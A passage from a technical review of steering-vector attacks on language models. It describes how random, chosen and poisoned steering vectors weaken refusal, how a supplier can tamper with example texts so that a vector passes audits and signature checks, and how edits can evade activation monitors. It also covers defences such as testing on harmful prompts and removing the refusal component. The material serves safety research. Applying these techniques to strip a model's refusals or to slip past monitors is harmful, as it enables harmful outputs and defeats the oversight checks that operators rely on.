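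Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct showed no such benefit. Its perplexity rose from 4.0 to 6.5 with unscaled edits and to 7.8 with rescaled ones. A filter on the output might detect an increase of that size, but its false-positive rate would depend on how many ordinary replies have equally high perplexity, which an average doesn't measure.

Random and gradient edits are rescaled to exactly the same length, so the table fairly tests whether direction affects attack success at that length. It does not show how much shorter a gradient edit could be and still work as well as a random one. The closest evidence is a plot for a small Llama base model, averaged over 20 examples, in which the loss changed much more sharply along the gradient direction than along a random one.

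### A thousand random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested many more random directions, applying each of 1,000 random vectors to 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. They used one layer per experiment and averaged over all the vectors, so the result estimates the effect of adding a single random vector without searching for a good one.

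In the first version of *The Rogue Scalpel*, random steering raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request. The revised abstract for ICLR 2026 gives a range of 1% to 13%.

In the first version, the main tests on the full benchmark added random vectors 1.5 to 2 times as long as the average activation, a third of the way through the model. In the revised version, the vectors were 0.5 to 0.75 times as long as the average activation and were added at the middle layer. The shorter vectors are a likely reason for the lower rates, but the layer also changed and a newer release replaced one of the Llama models, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

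The change also matters for detection. A random edit is nearly at right angles to the activation, so adding an edit c times as long as the activation multiplies the activation's length by about √(1 + c²). The first version's edits would therefore make a typical activation 80% to 124% longer. The revised ones would make it 12% to 25% longer, which is much easier to miss if activations in normal runs already vary in length. Korznikov and colleagues did not measure how detectable either kind was.

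Even the revised maximum of 13% is far below the 41% to 65% that Gu and colleagues found for random edits at the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose that layer after seeing the results, while Korznikov and colleagues averaged over vectors at a fixed layer. The two groups also used different harmful requests and edits of different lengths.

Their judges also followed different rules. Korznikov and colleagues told theirs to classify a reply as safe if it agreed to help but contained nothing harmful. Gu and colleagues gave their judge no such rule, and their printed example of a successful edited reply is a single sentence that announces a guide but gives no steps. In some of their successes, the model may therefore have stopped refusing without giving useful help. In a check of 100 replies that Korznikov and colleagues' judge had labelled harmful, people agreed with 94 of the labels.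 The lower figures are probably a better estimate of how often one random vector produces a harmful answer.

Making a random edit longer increases its success only up to a point. The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* tested a single request and found that Falcon3-7B answered it most often, 4% of the time, when the edit was as long as the average activation. Llama3-8B reached 8% at twice that length. Edits that are too long make the reply incoherent, and the judge counts incoherent replies as safe.

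### Why random directions work

Random edits probably don't break refusal by moving activations along the refusal direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and that direction is typically about 1/64, so an edit three-quarters as long as the average activation moves the activation along it by only about 1.2% of the average activation's length. Yet 387 of the 1,000 random vectors that Korznikov and colleagues tried on Llama3.1-8B broke refusal on at least five of the 100 requests.

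Each vector also tended to work only on certain requests, and its success on a request in one category did little to predict its success in another. A vector that simply suppressed refusal should have worked more broadly. The vectors probably disturb many parts of the computation at once, which is enough to make the model comply with some requests it would otherwise have narrowly refused.

Korznikov and colleagues built a general attack from these unreliable vectors. They looked for 20 random vectors that each made the model answer the same harmful request, averaged them, and scaled the average back to length 1. In the paper's first version, the combined vector broke refusal on average about four times as often as random vectors did, when tested on 99 other requests. The success rate rose from 5.7% to 63.4% on Falcon3-7B and about doubled to 50.4% on Llama3-70B, but the combined vector did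 worse than random vectors on Qwen2.5-32B.

Averaging successful vectors can produce a stronger attack if they share a small component that weakens refusal. Suppose each vector has length 1 and a shared component of 0.03, about twice the typical size for a random vector in 4,096 dimensions. Averaging 20 of them leaves that component at 0.03, while the other components point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, shrinking to about 1/√20, or 0.22. Scaling the average back to length 1 raises the shared component to about 0.13, more than four times its original size.

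The combined vector is a chosen edit because someone selected its random components for their effect. Selecting them requires no access to the model's weights or gradients. A customer of a service that accepts steering vectors could do it by sending the same harmful request a few hundred times, each time with a different vector, and reading the replies. The host could look for this pattern of requests without examining activations.

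### Vectors meant for harmless purposes

Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama3.1-8B with features from a sparse autoencoder. Each feature gives a direction that can be labeled with a concept, and some of the most harmful features had innocuous labels such as "brand identity". They added the "brand identity" feature through Goodfire's public steering service, using its default settings, and got answers to requests for a scam email and other harmful material. Some answers opened with a disclaimer and then complied, so a filter that searches for stock refusal phrases could mistake them for refusals.

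The first version of the paper reported that these features were 2 to 4 percentage points more dangerous than random directions, but the revised abstract says only that the harm is comparable. The number of features that broke refusal on at least five requests fell from 668 of 1,000 in the first version to 353 in the revised text, although a figure caption still gives the old number. The new count is close to the 387 for random vectors on the same model, but the comparison is loose because Goodfire trained the autoencoder on layer 19, while the random vectors were added at the middle layer.

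The harmful features had almost no overlap with the refusal direction. Among the seven that broke refusal on the most requests, cosine similarity with that direction ranged from −0.022 to 0.024, about what random directions would give. A monitor that checks only the refusal direction would probably miss these features.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied what happens when developers steer their own models to make them more useful. Their attacker can only type prompts. They built one vector to reduce unnecessary refusals, using 100 harmless instructions paired with refusing and compliant openings. They built another to make the model reply in JSON, a common data format, using 400 examples with and without an instruction to use it.

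Both vectors worked as intended. On Gemma-7B-it, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON outputs from 69% to 81%. But both also made the models answer more of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, another standard test. The compliance vector raised the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised it on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0% to 11.5%.

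The compliance result is less surprising than the JSON one. Xiong and colleagues made the compliance vector by finding a direction that separated refusal from compliance and reversing its sign, so it is close in purpose to an attack on refusal, although they used only harmless instructions to make it. The JSON vector has no obvious connection to safety, but the main experiments don't compare it with random vectors of the same length. Random edits in *The Rogue Scalpel* produced rates of up to 13%, though on other models and requests, so the JSON vector's 11.5% might reflect the disturbance that any edit causes rather than anything specific to JSON.

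Steering also made some prompt attacks more effective. An automated attack called CoP, which rewrites a request using persuasive strategies, succeeded against unsteered Llama-2-7B-Chat 77% of the time. The rate rose to 95% with the compliance vector and 88.75% with the JSON vector. The researchers tested two other attacks on only 50 requests each, so the JSON vector's gains of 4 and 6 percentage points amount to two and three extra successes.

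The JSON edit is also a better example of statistical alignment than the one Gu and colleagues used. The method adds just enough of the vector to each activation to raise its component along that vector to the average for prompts that ask for JSON. A monitor checking that direction would measure a normal value for a JSON request. To detect the edit, it would have to check whether the prompt had asked for JSON, or find an unusual combination of values elsewhere in the activation.

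Xiong and colleagues found some evidence that both vectors make harmful requests resemble harmless ones internally. They used t-SNE to reduce activations from a late layer to two dimensions, then drew a line between the harmful and harmless requests. With steering, 60.8% of harmful requests fell on the harmless side for the compliance vector and 58.2% for the JSON vector. This fits the idea that an edit can hide an attack by moving activations into a normal region. But t-SNE distorts distances, so the percentages might be quite different in the full activation space.

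They also compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, and found the largest differences in the first few tokens of the reply. Models usually begin a refusal there, and a reply that starts by complying tends to keep complying. An edit that disrupts those tokens could therefore weaken refusal without targeting harmful content. This may be part of why vectors for formatting can weaken refusal.

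*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering raised attack success by up to 57% and lowered it by up to 50% across the behaviours and models tested. A vector for "self-awareness", for example, raised the attack success rate on Qwen 14B from 4% to 42%. The paper attributes these effects to overlap with a subspace (a set of several directions) involved in refusal. This does not necessarily conflict with the tiny cosines for sparse autoencoder features, since a vector can overlap with a larger refusal subspace while being perpendicular to a particular direction in it. The two papers also tested different kinds of vectors, which may work in different ways.

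### What random edits can be a baseline for

Random edits of the same length are a good baseline for measuring how much an edit's direction contributes to its effect. The comparison should average over many draws, because a single seed can shift the result as much as it did for Gu and colleagues. It should also include every draw, since a baseline that reports only the vectors that worked is no longer random.

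A detection study should not use random edits as examples of normal operation, because it would then count a warning about one as a false alarm, even though the model may answer harmful requests under that edit. The study should measure the false-positive rate on unedited runs, and also on runs with authorised steering if the service allows it. Authorised steering can still be unsafe, as the JSON vector shows, so a service that steers its own model also needs to test refusal with the steering switched on.

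Random edits also cannot always match a chosen edit's attack success. The highest rate for random directions in either version of *The Rogue Scalpel* was 27%, whereas Arditi and colleagues got Qwen 7B to answer 79% of harmful requests by removing the refusal direction. The models and requests differ, but random edits may be unable to reach 79% at any length. If so, researchers would have to match the edits by length or by how much they disturb the output.

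## Small edits that leave the output fluent

A person who sees only a model's replies can notice an edit to its activations only if the text looks wrong. A deliberately chosen edit can control a reply almost token by token, or change its tone and topic, and still leave readable English. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a random edit of the same magnitude disrupts the output more or less than a chosen one.

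### Dictating the text

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much text an attacker could dictate by editing activations at the start of a prompt. Each test used a prompt and a target reply, both made of random tokens. Fort used gradients to search step by step for an edit that made the model produce the target. The edit changed only the vectors for the first few tokens, before the first layer processed them.

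As the target grew longer, the model got a smaller share of it right. The length at which that share fell to half, t_max, followed a simple formula:

t_max = κfa/n

Here a is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, f is the fraction of each activation's entries the attacker may change, and n is the number of prompts, each with its own target, that a single edit must handle. The attack multiplier κ is the number of output tokens that one fully controlled activation can force. Fort measured this constant separately for each model.

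For Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, κ is about 128. Each activation has 2,048 entries, so the attacker needs to control about 16 entries for every output token. One controlled activation forced 124 tokens, two forced 262 and four forced 511, all close to the formula's predictions. Eight forced 910, somewhat fewer than the predicted 1,027. A single edit that had to work on eight prompts forced about 17 tokens for each.

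| Model | Entries per activation | κ | Entries per forced token | Attack resistance χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.1 | 26.8 |
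| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 28.9 |

The last column counts in bits. Attack resistance is

χ = dp / (κ log₂V),

where d is the number of entries, p is the number of bits per entry and V is the vocabulary size. One Pythia-70M activation holds 8,192 bits and forces 24.2 tokens of about 15.6 bits each, or 378 bits, so the attacker controls about 22 bits of input for each bit of output.

Fort describes attack resistance (κ) as remarkably constant, at roughly 16 to 25, but values in the full table range from 15 to 49. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same number of parameters and activation entries, yet κ is nearly twice as high for Phi-1.5. Pythia-2.8B has more activation entries than Pythia-1.4B but a lower κ. The number of entries matters, but something else, perhaps the training data, matters about as much.

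The word "forced" also slightly overstates the result. At t_max, the model gets only half of the target tokens right, and in the published procedure it predicts each token after being given the correct earlier ones. In ordinary generation, one wrong token could change the rest of the reply. An attacker who needs every token to be right must use a shorter target.

Swapping prompt tokens gives far less control than changing activations. On Pythia-70M, Fort replaced tokens one at a time, trying the whole vocabulary at each position and keeping the best choice. Forcing one output token took about 12 replacements, and forcing four took about 33. The averaged multiplier is 0.12, compared with 24.2 for activations, a ratio of about 200. Counting bits predicts a ratio of about 500, so each bit controlled in the tokens gives more control over the output than each bit controlled in the activations.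 Fort attributes this to training, which teaches a model to respond to tokens, not to arbitrary vectors. A better search than this greedy one might find stronger token attacks and narrow the gap further.

A long gap between the edit and the target tokens offers little protection. With up to 100 unedited tokens in between, κ for Pythia-70M did not visibly fall. With 2,000, one edited activation could still force about eight tokens. A monitor that checked only the end of a long prompt would not examine the edited activation, although it might detect the edit's effects on later activations.

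None of this shows that a small edit is enough. Fort put no limit on the edit's length and listed length-limited edits as future work. In one example, changing 25 of the 1,024 entries in the first token's activation made a model complete "1 + 2 =" with "turtle". The 25 changes have a combined length of about 17.7, but Fort doesn't give the original activation's length, so the edit's relative size is unclear.

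Random target tokens would look like gibberish to any reader, but the method also works on ordinary text. By changing all 1,024 entries of the same token, Fort made the model answer the sum with 40 tokens of poetry. The English is fluent, so a reader would notice only that the answer doesn't fit the question, and an attacker could pick a target that does fit. Fort's early tests found no big difference in how hard ordinary and random text are to force. This counts slightly against the bit-counting theory, under which ordinary text should take less control to force because it is much more predictable.

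Fort did not test random edits, but they would almost certainly fail at this goal. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a random edit has roughly a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing one randomly chosen target token and practically no chance of producing ten in a row. Making the random edit larger would not let it match the chosen edit's success.

### Fluent text from very long edits

Steering vectors give looser control, and researchers have measured how they affect text quality. Turner and colleagues used a "Love" minus "Hate" vector to make two models continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. They had a separate model compute the perplexity of each continuation, given the start of the review, and scored from 0 to 1 how closely the continuation matched the prompt in meaning.

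| Model and change of sentiment | Wanted sentiment, before → after | Perplexity, before → after | Relevance, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, positive to negative | 18% → 43% | 9.0 → 24.2 | 0.43 → 0.39 |
| OPT, negative to positive | 45% → 56% | 9.4 → 21.0 | 0.42 → 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B, positive to negative | 14% → 27% | 5.8 → 8.6 | 0.44 → 0.35 |
| Llama-3-8B, negative to positive | 42% → 67% | 6.1 → 15.2 | 0.43 → 0.28 |

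Every edit raised perplexity, and on each model the larger change in sentiment came with the larger rise. Part of that rise is unavoidable, because a review that begins as a complaint and ends as praise is surprising however well it reads. Prompting OPT to make the same change raised perplexity to more than 50, so a perplexity filter would flag the prompted output more readily than the edited output. Using the same vector only to make Llama-3-8B less toxic raised perplexity from 6.3 to 6.7. A reader probably wouldn't notice that increase, but toxicity also fell only slightly.

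Tests of general ability may also fail to reveal an edit. Turner and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL nearly 30,000 general-knowledge sentences to complete, with and without the wedding vector, and the right word was about as likely to appear among its top guesses either way. On text unrelated to weddings, the vector changed perplexity by less than 1%, while putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence raised it by 13%. A user who never raised the vector's topic would have had little reason to suspect an edit. These results cover one vector at a modest strength, on a model with limited abilities.

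A large edit can also leave the output fluent. An "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, added to GPT-2-XL at layer 20, worked well at strength 10, where it was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 90% of what later layers received at the edited tokens came from the vector and 10% from the prompt.

The text probably stayed fluent for two reasons. GPT-2-XL rescales each vector to a standard size before it enters a layer's attention block or MLP, so extra length alone does little harm. The edit also covered only two tokens near the start, so the activations for the rest of the prompt could still carry its meaning. The edit would be much easier to detect by monitoring activations than by reading the output, since the edited activations would be roughly nine to eleven times their normal length.

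The layer and token position of the edit matter as well as its strength. The wedding vector worked at GPT-2-XL's first layer, worked best at layer 6 and weakened after that. Editing later tokens steered the model more strongly, but editing the last token reliably broke the syntax. At strength 100, a wedding vector added at layer 20 produced broken sentences about weddings. An attacker who wants natural text therefore has to give up some control over the reply.

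### The random-vector test on GPT-2-XL

Turner and colleagues also tried random vectors, drawn from a Gaussian distribution and scaled, token by token, to the length of the anger vector at strength 1. The model's continuations looked much like its unedited ones. When the random vectors were scaled to the length of the strength-10 vector, the output changed noticeably but stayed about as coherent.

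Turner and colleagues then ran dozens of prompts with the anger vector, with a random vector and with no edit, and used KL divergence to measure how far each vector moved the next-token probabilities. The random vector moved the probabilities more, and the researchers take this to mean that the anger vector has more targeted effects.

This seems to support the claim that chosen edits are harder to detect, at least for someone comparing output probabilities with those of an unedited run. But the comparison seems to have used strength 1, a tenth of the strength at which the anger vector worked well. A human reader would probably find the chosen edit easier to detect. At strength 10, the anger vector made the model insult the user, while an equally long random vector left coherent prose with no obvious theme. KL divergence counts every change in probability, including shifts between equally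 suitable words that no reader would notice.

### Plateaus around normal activations

Work on GPT-2 from 2024 onwards suggests the opposite. It began with a post by Heimersheim and Mendel on activation plateaus, which other researchers call stable regions. A small edit to a normal activation has little effect on the output, but the effect grows quickly once the edit passes a certain length. Heimersheim and Mendel found that an edit towards another real activation left the plateau at a shorter length than an edit in a random direction.

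Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that part of this comparison was unfair, because moving one activation towards another also removes some of the first. For example, moving halfway from (10, 0) to (0, 10) gives (5, 5), which loses half of the original activation. In GPT-2-small, the smallest GPT-2 model, edits that removed some of the original activation in this way changed the output more than edits that did not.

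Lee and Heimersheim added the difference between two unrelated activations to a third. They made every edit at layer 6 and averaged the results over about 2 million tokens of web text. Differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between artificial ones drawn with the same mean and covariance. Both changed the output more than uniformly random directions of equal length. The pattern was less clear for individual tokens than on average.

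The usual random baseline affects the model only mildly, even though it includes low-variance directions, which a test based on Mahalanobis distance weights heavily. Such a test can therefore easily detect a random edit whose effect on the output a reader would barely notice.

The choice of baseline also affects how researchers judge sparse autoencoders, which can carry a hidden edit. Earlier work had found that replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction changed GPT-2's output far more than a uniformly random error of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim found that most of this excess disappeared against the covariance-matched baseline, though the result varied by layer. Someone who used the uniform baseline to check a downloaded autoencoder for tampering could easily conclude that it had been sabotaged when it had not.

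*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found the model more sensitive to edits towards real activations than to random edits, though the objection about removing the original may apply there too. Synthetic activations, assembled from autoencoder features, lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. The robustness may therefore be limited to activations the model produces. If so, an attacker who moves an activation to a value the model wouldn't produce can't count on later layers to absorb further disturbance.

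### Larger models

The plateaus are not peculiar to GPT-2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, studied six newer models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They turned each activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length:

h′ = cos(θ) h + sin(θ) ‖h‖ u

Here θ is the rotation angle and u is a unit vector perpendicular to h. Edits with the same angle have the same length, so the comparison is norm-matched. A monitor that checks only the length of activations would miss all these edits.

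Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim edited the last token's activation at layer 2 in short texts and measured how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer. They compared random directions with chosen ones, which were differences in mean activation between matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In their worked example on Gemma-2-9B, edits along the gender and wealth directions moved the later activation further than edits along random directions did. This held for at least 63% of the 30 texts at every angle.

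This is evidence against the claim that chosen edits are harder to detect, at least for a monitor that reads late layers. The model's computation shrinks the random edit more than the chosen one before they reach those layers. But this was measured in ordinary distance, and a monitor based on Mahalanobis distance could still rank the two edits differently, depending on where the remaining disturbance lies.

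Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mixed pairs of directions to find out whether the language model treats the pure ones specially. They modeled the response as a function of the sum of the edit's components along each direction, each raised to a power p. An even mixture of two equally sensitive directions disturbs the language model as much as either one alone if p is 2, and less if p is above 2. They measured p at about 2.3 for the chosen directions and about 2 for random ones.

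An even mixture of two directions has slightly less effect than a pure direction. To match the pure direction, the mixture needs a sin(θ) larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is about 1.05 when p is 2.3. If the rule extended to 4,096 equally sensitive directions, which is a long extrapolation, an edit spread evenly over all of them would need a factor of about 1.7. By comparison, a random edit typically changes a single linear score about 64 times less than an edit of the same size aimed at that score. A chosen direction may therefore be far better at changing its target while disturbing the model only somewhat more overall.

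### Why the tests disagree

The GPT-2-XL result is harder to explain because the anger vector is itself a difference between two real activations. Based on Lee and Heimersheim's averages, such a vector should have changed the output more than uniform noise. Turner and colleagues reported a similar case, in which a vector made from a string of typed nonsense disrupted the text at about the length where Gaussian noise had no visible effect.

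| Test | Model | Place of the edit | Measure | Larger disturbance at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | GPT-2-XL | Layer 20, two early tokens | Next-token probabilities | Random |
| Lee and Heimersheim | GPT-2-small | Layer 6, all token positions | Next-token probabilities | Differences of activations |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Gemma-2-9B (example) | Layer 2, last token | Distance at a late layer | Chosen |

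The simplest explanation is that Turner and colleagues tested only one chosen vector. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, differed by up to about 70 times between the least and most responsive directions. The anger vector could easily be one of the less responsive ones, and on Llama-1-13B it failed to make the text angry.

The way the edit is added may also matter. If a vector points partly along the existing activation, part of it only lengthens the activation, and the model's rescaling removes most of that change. A random vector is nearly at right angles to the activation, so almost all of it goes into changing the activation's direction. If the anger vector was partly aligned with the activations it was added to, that alone would have reduced its effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoided this problem by rotating every activation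 by the same angle.

The choice of layer to edit could explain some of the gap between GPT-2-XL and the newer models. Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the edit from the measurement. An edit at layer 2 passes through almost the whole model, while an edit at layer 20 of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers leaves random noise fewer layers in which to fade. But Lee and Heimersheim edited halfway through a 12-layer model and still found that uniform noise was the weaker disturbance.

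The anger vector's length is a less likely cause. At strength 1, the vector was about as long as the activation, so the edit was large, but the gender and wealth directions beat the random ones at every angle. The choice of edited tokens is a more likely cause. In most of the GPT-2-XL prompts, the edit could affect the next token only through attention to two earlier tokens, and attention may have passed on less of the anger vector than of the noise.

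The later results deserve more weight because they average over many texts or directions and come from more carefully controlled comparisons. They suggest that a chosen edit usually disturbs the model more than uniform noise of the same length, though the GPT-2-XL test shows that there are exceptions.

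## Steering vectors poisoned through their example texts

A user can try out someone else's steering vector before installing it. If the vector comes with the example texts that produced it, the user can also read those and recompute the vector. But a supplier can change a few words in the texts so that the vector passes all these checks and still weakens the model's refusal.

### The Trojan Activation Attack

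Researchers first tried in 2023 to hide a harmful steering vector in something other people would use. *Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2024) considers an attacker who adds a vector to an open model and offers the altered model through a download site or web service. Wang and Shu computed the vector from differences between the target chat model's activations and those of a less carefully trained model.

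They tested the attack on four tasks. With ordinary free-form prompts, two 7-billion-parameter models changed as follows:

| Task | Measure | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Answers both true and informative | 65% → 55% | 29% → 25% |
| Toxicity | Toxic replies | 3% → 83% | 35% → 94% |
| Bias | Average sentiment towards groups (−1 to 1) | 0.67 → 0.23 | 0.33 → 0.17 |
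| Harmfulness | Harmful requests refused | 76% → 48% | 82% → 2% |

The last row overstates the harm. Wang and Shu counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and they acknowledge that the replies not counted as refusals were sometimes of little practical use, such as plainly poor code for sending spam.

They call the attack stealthy because it leaves the prompt unchanged, so a prompt filter can't detect it. But they didn't test a detector that examines activations, or compare their vectors with random ones.

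Wang and Shu proposed two countermeasures and tested neither. One is to check that a deployed model contains no extra files, which doesn't help a user who adds a steering vector on purpose. The other is to design models to produce meaningless output when a vector is added, which would also disable legitimate steering.

### How changed words turn a vector

Aidakhmetov and colleagues studied a supplier who hides the attack in the example texts used to compute a steering vector. The supplier publishes a bundle containing pairs of texts, the vector, a recommended strength, and a certificate that lets the user confirm the vector came from those texts. Both texts in a pair make the same request, but one adds an instruction, such as to answer in lowercase letters. The difference between the mean activations of the texts with and without the instruction gives a vector for lowercase writing.

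The supplier leaves the instruction alone and replaces other words, mostly with near-synonyms. The aim is to make the vector v point as far away from refusal as possible while the texts still read naturally. In symbols, the supplier tries to maximise

cos(v, −r̂) = −(v · r̂) / ‖v‖,

where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1.

This can work because a model represents lowercase writing and refusal as directions in the same activation space, not in separate entries of an activation. Texts about one can therefore vary in their component along the other. Replacing "letter" with "message" slightly changes the whole activation, usually including its component along the refusal direction.

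One such change has little effect. Averaging largely cancels random shifts but preserves those in the same direction, so the supplier picks words that all shift the average the same way.

For example, take a refusal direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a clean lowercase vector (4, −3), which is perpendicular to it. Suppose the word changes move the activation of every text with the instruction by (−0.75, −1) and of every text without it by (0.75, 1). The difference between the averages then changes by (−1.5, −2), so the poisoned vector is (2.5, −5). This is the clean vector plus 2.5 units in the direction away from refusal, and its cosine with −r̂ is about 0.45.

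### Attack success in two models

Aidakhmetov and colleagues poisoned datasets for two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they built vectors for four attributes: writing in Spanish, writing in French, using only lowercase letters, and using bold text. Each of the eight datasets had 20 pairs of texts. The researchers ran the attack three times per dataset with different random seeds, then tested every vector on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Three language models judged the replies to harmful prompts by majority vote and were told to count incoherent or off-topic replies as safe.

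The attack changed about 120 tokens per dataset, or 4% to 6% of those it was allowed to change. With the poisoned vectors, the models answered 20% to 55% of the harmful requests, depending on the dataset. These rates were 19 to 51 percentage points higher than with clean vectors at the same strength. The lowercase vector on Llama had the largest rise, from 4% to 55%, although results for that dataset varied considerably between seeds.

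The clean vectors had almost no refusal component, with cosines between −0.10 and 0.10. The poisoned ones had average cosines of 0.22 to 0.59 with −r̂. Vectors that turned further generally broke refusal more often, but the relationship was loose:

| Dataset | Rise in cosine with −r̂ | Rise in attack success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, bold | 0.49 | 44 |
| Llama, lowercase | 0.47 | 51 |
| Gemma, bold | 0.37 | 25 |
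| Llama, Spanish | 0.35 | 19 |

These figures are for vectors added only while the model processed the prompt. Aidakhmetov and colleagues also added two of the poisoned vectors at every generated token, using lower strengths. Attack success rose from 2% to 43% for Gemma's Spanish vector and from 6% to 40% for Llama's lowercase vector, so the attack isn't limited to vectors added during prompt processing.

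The study has no control that changes the same number of words at random. Random vectors can break refusal too, so some of the rise could in principle come from general disturbance. But most of the rise disappeared when the researchers removed the vectors' refusal component, as described below. A random change to a vector in thousands of dimensions has almost no such component, so removing that component would have made little difference if general disturbance were the cause.

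### Checks that a poisoned bundle passes

The changes to the texts include replacing "write" with "describe", "short" with "concise" and "poem" with "poetry". These look like ordinary paraphrases, and the user has no original to compare them with. A few changes are clumsier, such as "recipe" becoming "receipt" in one text and "photosynthesis" becoming "photosynthetic" in another, but people make mistakes like these too.

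An automated reader did only slightly better. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag any text that seemed harmful or tampered with. In a calibration set, it flagged all 128 harmful prompts and none of the 128 harmless ones. Among the example texts, it flagged 17 of the 960 poisoned ones (1.8%) and none of the 320 clean ones.

That figure understates how well the audit works, because a user accepts or rejects a whole bundle of 40 texts. The audit raised 17 flags across 24 poisoned bundles. Eleven were for versions of one request, to explain a refrigerator to a 10-year-old, in which the attack had replaced "refrigerator" with words such as "bartender" or "harem". Each bundle presumably contains that request twice, with and without the instruction, so the flags must cover at least six bundles and could cover as many as 17. A user who rejected any bundle with a flag would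 therefore have caught between 25% and about 70% of the poisoned bundles, with no false alarms on the clean texts.

Auditing the example texts wouldn't stop a careful supplier, who could run the same audit before publishing and replace any flagged text. The attack can work without the suspicious content that the audit is designed to find.

Recomputing the vector doesn't reveal poisoned texts either. The supplier computed it correctly from the published texts, so the user gets the same vector and the certificate is valid. Recomputation would expose a supplier who had swapped in a different vector, just as recomputing a host's activations can expose an undeclared edit. Digital signatures also miss poisoned texts, since they confirm only who published a file and that nobody has altered it since.

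Measuring a vector's length is little help in detecting poisoning. In seven of the eight cases, the poisoned vector was between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as the clean one. Llama's poisoned bold vector was 1.78 times as long, but only because the clean one was unusually short. The poisoned one was about as long as Llama's other vectors. Without the clean vectors for comparison, a user would have no reason to suspect any of the eight poisoned vectors based on length.

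The most natural test is to try the vector on harmless prompts, and a poisoned vector usually gives the expected result. In six of the eight cases, the share of replies with the advertised attribute changed by no more than 7 percentage points, and in the other two it rose by more than that. Llama's lowercase vector, the most dangerous of the eight, produced lowercase replies 91% of the time, compared with 83% for the clean version. The poisoned vectors didn't make harmless replies noticeably less fluent, and average perplexity fell in five cases.

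A vector can turn a long way towards −r̂ and still produce the advertised behaviour because most of its length remains in other directions. At a cosine of 0.59, the highest average in the study, the component orthogonal to refusal still has √(1 − 0.59²), or 81%, of the vector's length.

One bundle would fail this test. Even without poisoning, Gemma's lowercase vector produced lowercase replies only 14% of the time, so a user would probably reject it for not working.

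For a user who runs only these checks, the poisoned vector is harder to detect than a random one of the same length, because the random one wouldn't make the model write in Spanish. This difference doesn't depend on the variance of activations. The user has authorised an edit, so an alarm that detects edits to the activations would go off for the clean vector too.

### Testing on harmful prompts

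The user can detect the attack by running the steered model on harmful requests. Suppose the model answers 5% of them with a typical clean vector and 20% with a poisoned one, the lowest rate for poisoned vectors in the study. A user who tries 100 requests and rejects the vector if the model answers more than 10 would catch over 99% of these poisoned vectors and wrongly reject about 1% of clean ones. The user doesn't need the original texts or access to activations, but should test at the recommended strength, because a poisoned vector could pass at a lower one.

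This test can't show whether anyone tampered with the vector. Gemma answered 25% of harmful requests with its clean lowercase vector, and other vectors made for harmless purposes also weaken refusal by accident. Accidental weakening is still dangerous, so a user deciding whether to install a vector hardly needs to know whether it was deliberate.

A good test should include some well-known jailbreak prompts, because plain harmful requests may not be enough. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that steering usually changed attack success by less than 15 percentage points on plain requests, but often raised it by more than 30 when combined with simple jailbreak templates, such as one that tells the model not to apologise or refuse. With such a template, the "self-awareness" vector raised attack success on Qwen 14B to 80%, compared with 42% for the vector alone.

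A more elaborate plugin could also pass this test. Yan and colleagues built one that strengthened refusal of harmful requests but promoted chosen brands when users asked for shopping advice. While the model is running, their defence suppresses unusual edits and removes part of the change in activations between layers. It reduced the plugin's attack success by 80% in the configuration they tested. None of the eight steering libraries they audited had this kind of monitoring.

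### Removing the refusal component

A user can also clean a vector before installing it, by subtracting whatever part of it lies along the refusal direction:

v′ = v − (v · r̂) r̂

Attackers use this same operation to erase refusal from activations, but here it is applied to the steering vector. For the poisoned vector (2.5, −5) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the component v · r̂ is 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. Subtracting −2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (2.5, −5) + (1.5, 2) = (4, −3), which is the clean vector.

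Real vectors recover less fully, because word changes also shift them in other directions. Aidakhmetov and colleagues applied the formula to all their poisoned vectors and found that it closed an average of 82% of the gap in attack success between poisoned and clean ones. If a poisoned vector had a 50% success rate and its clean version 5%, closing 82% of the gap would leave about 13%. In three of the eight cases, success fell to the clean level or below.

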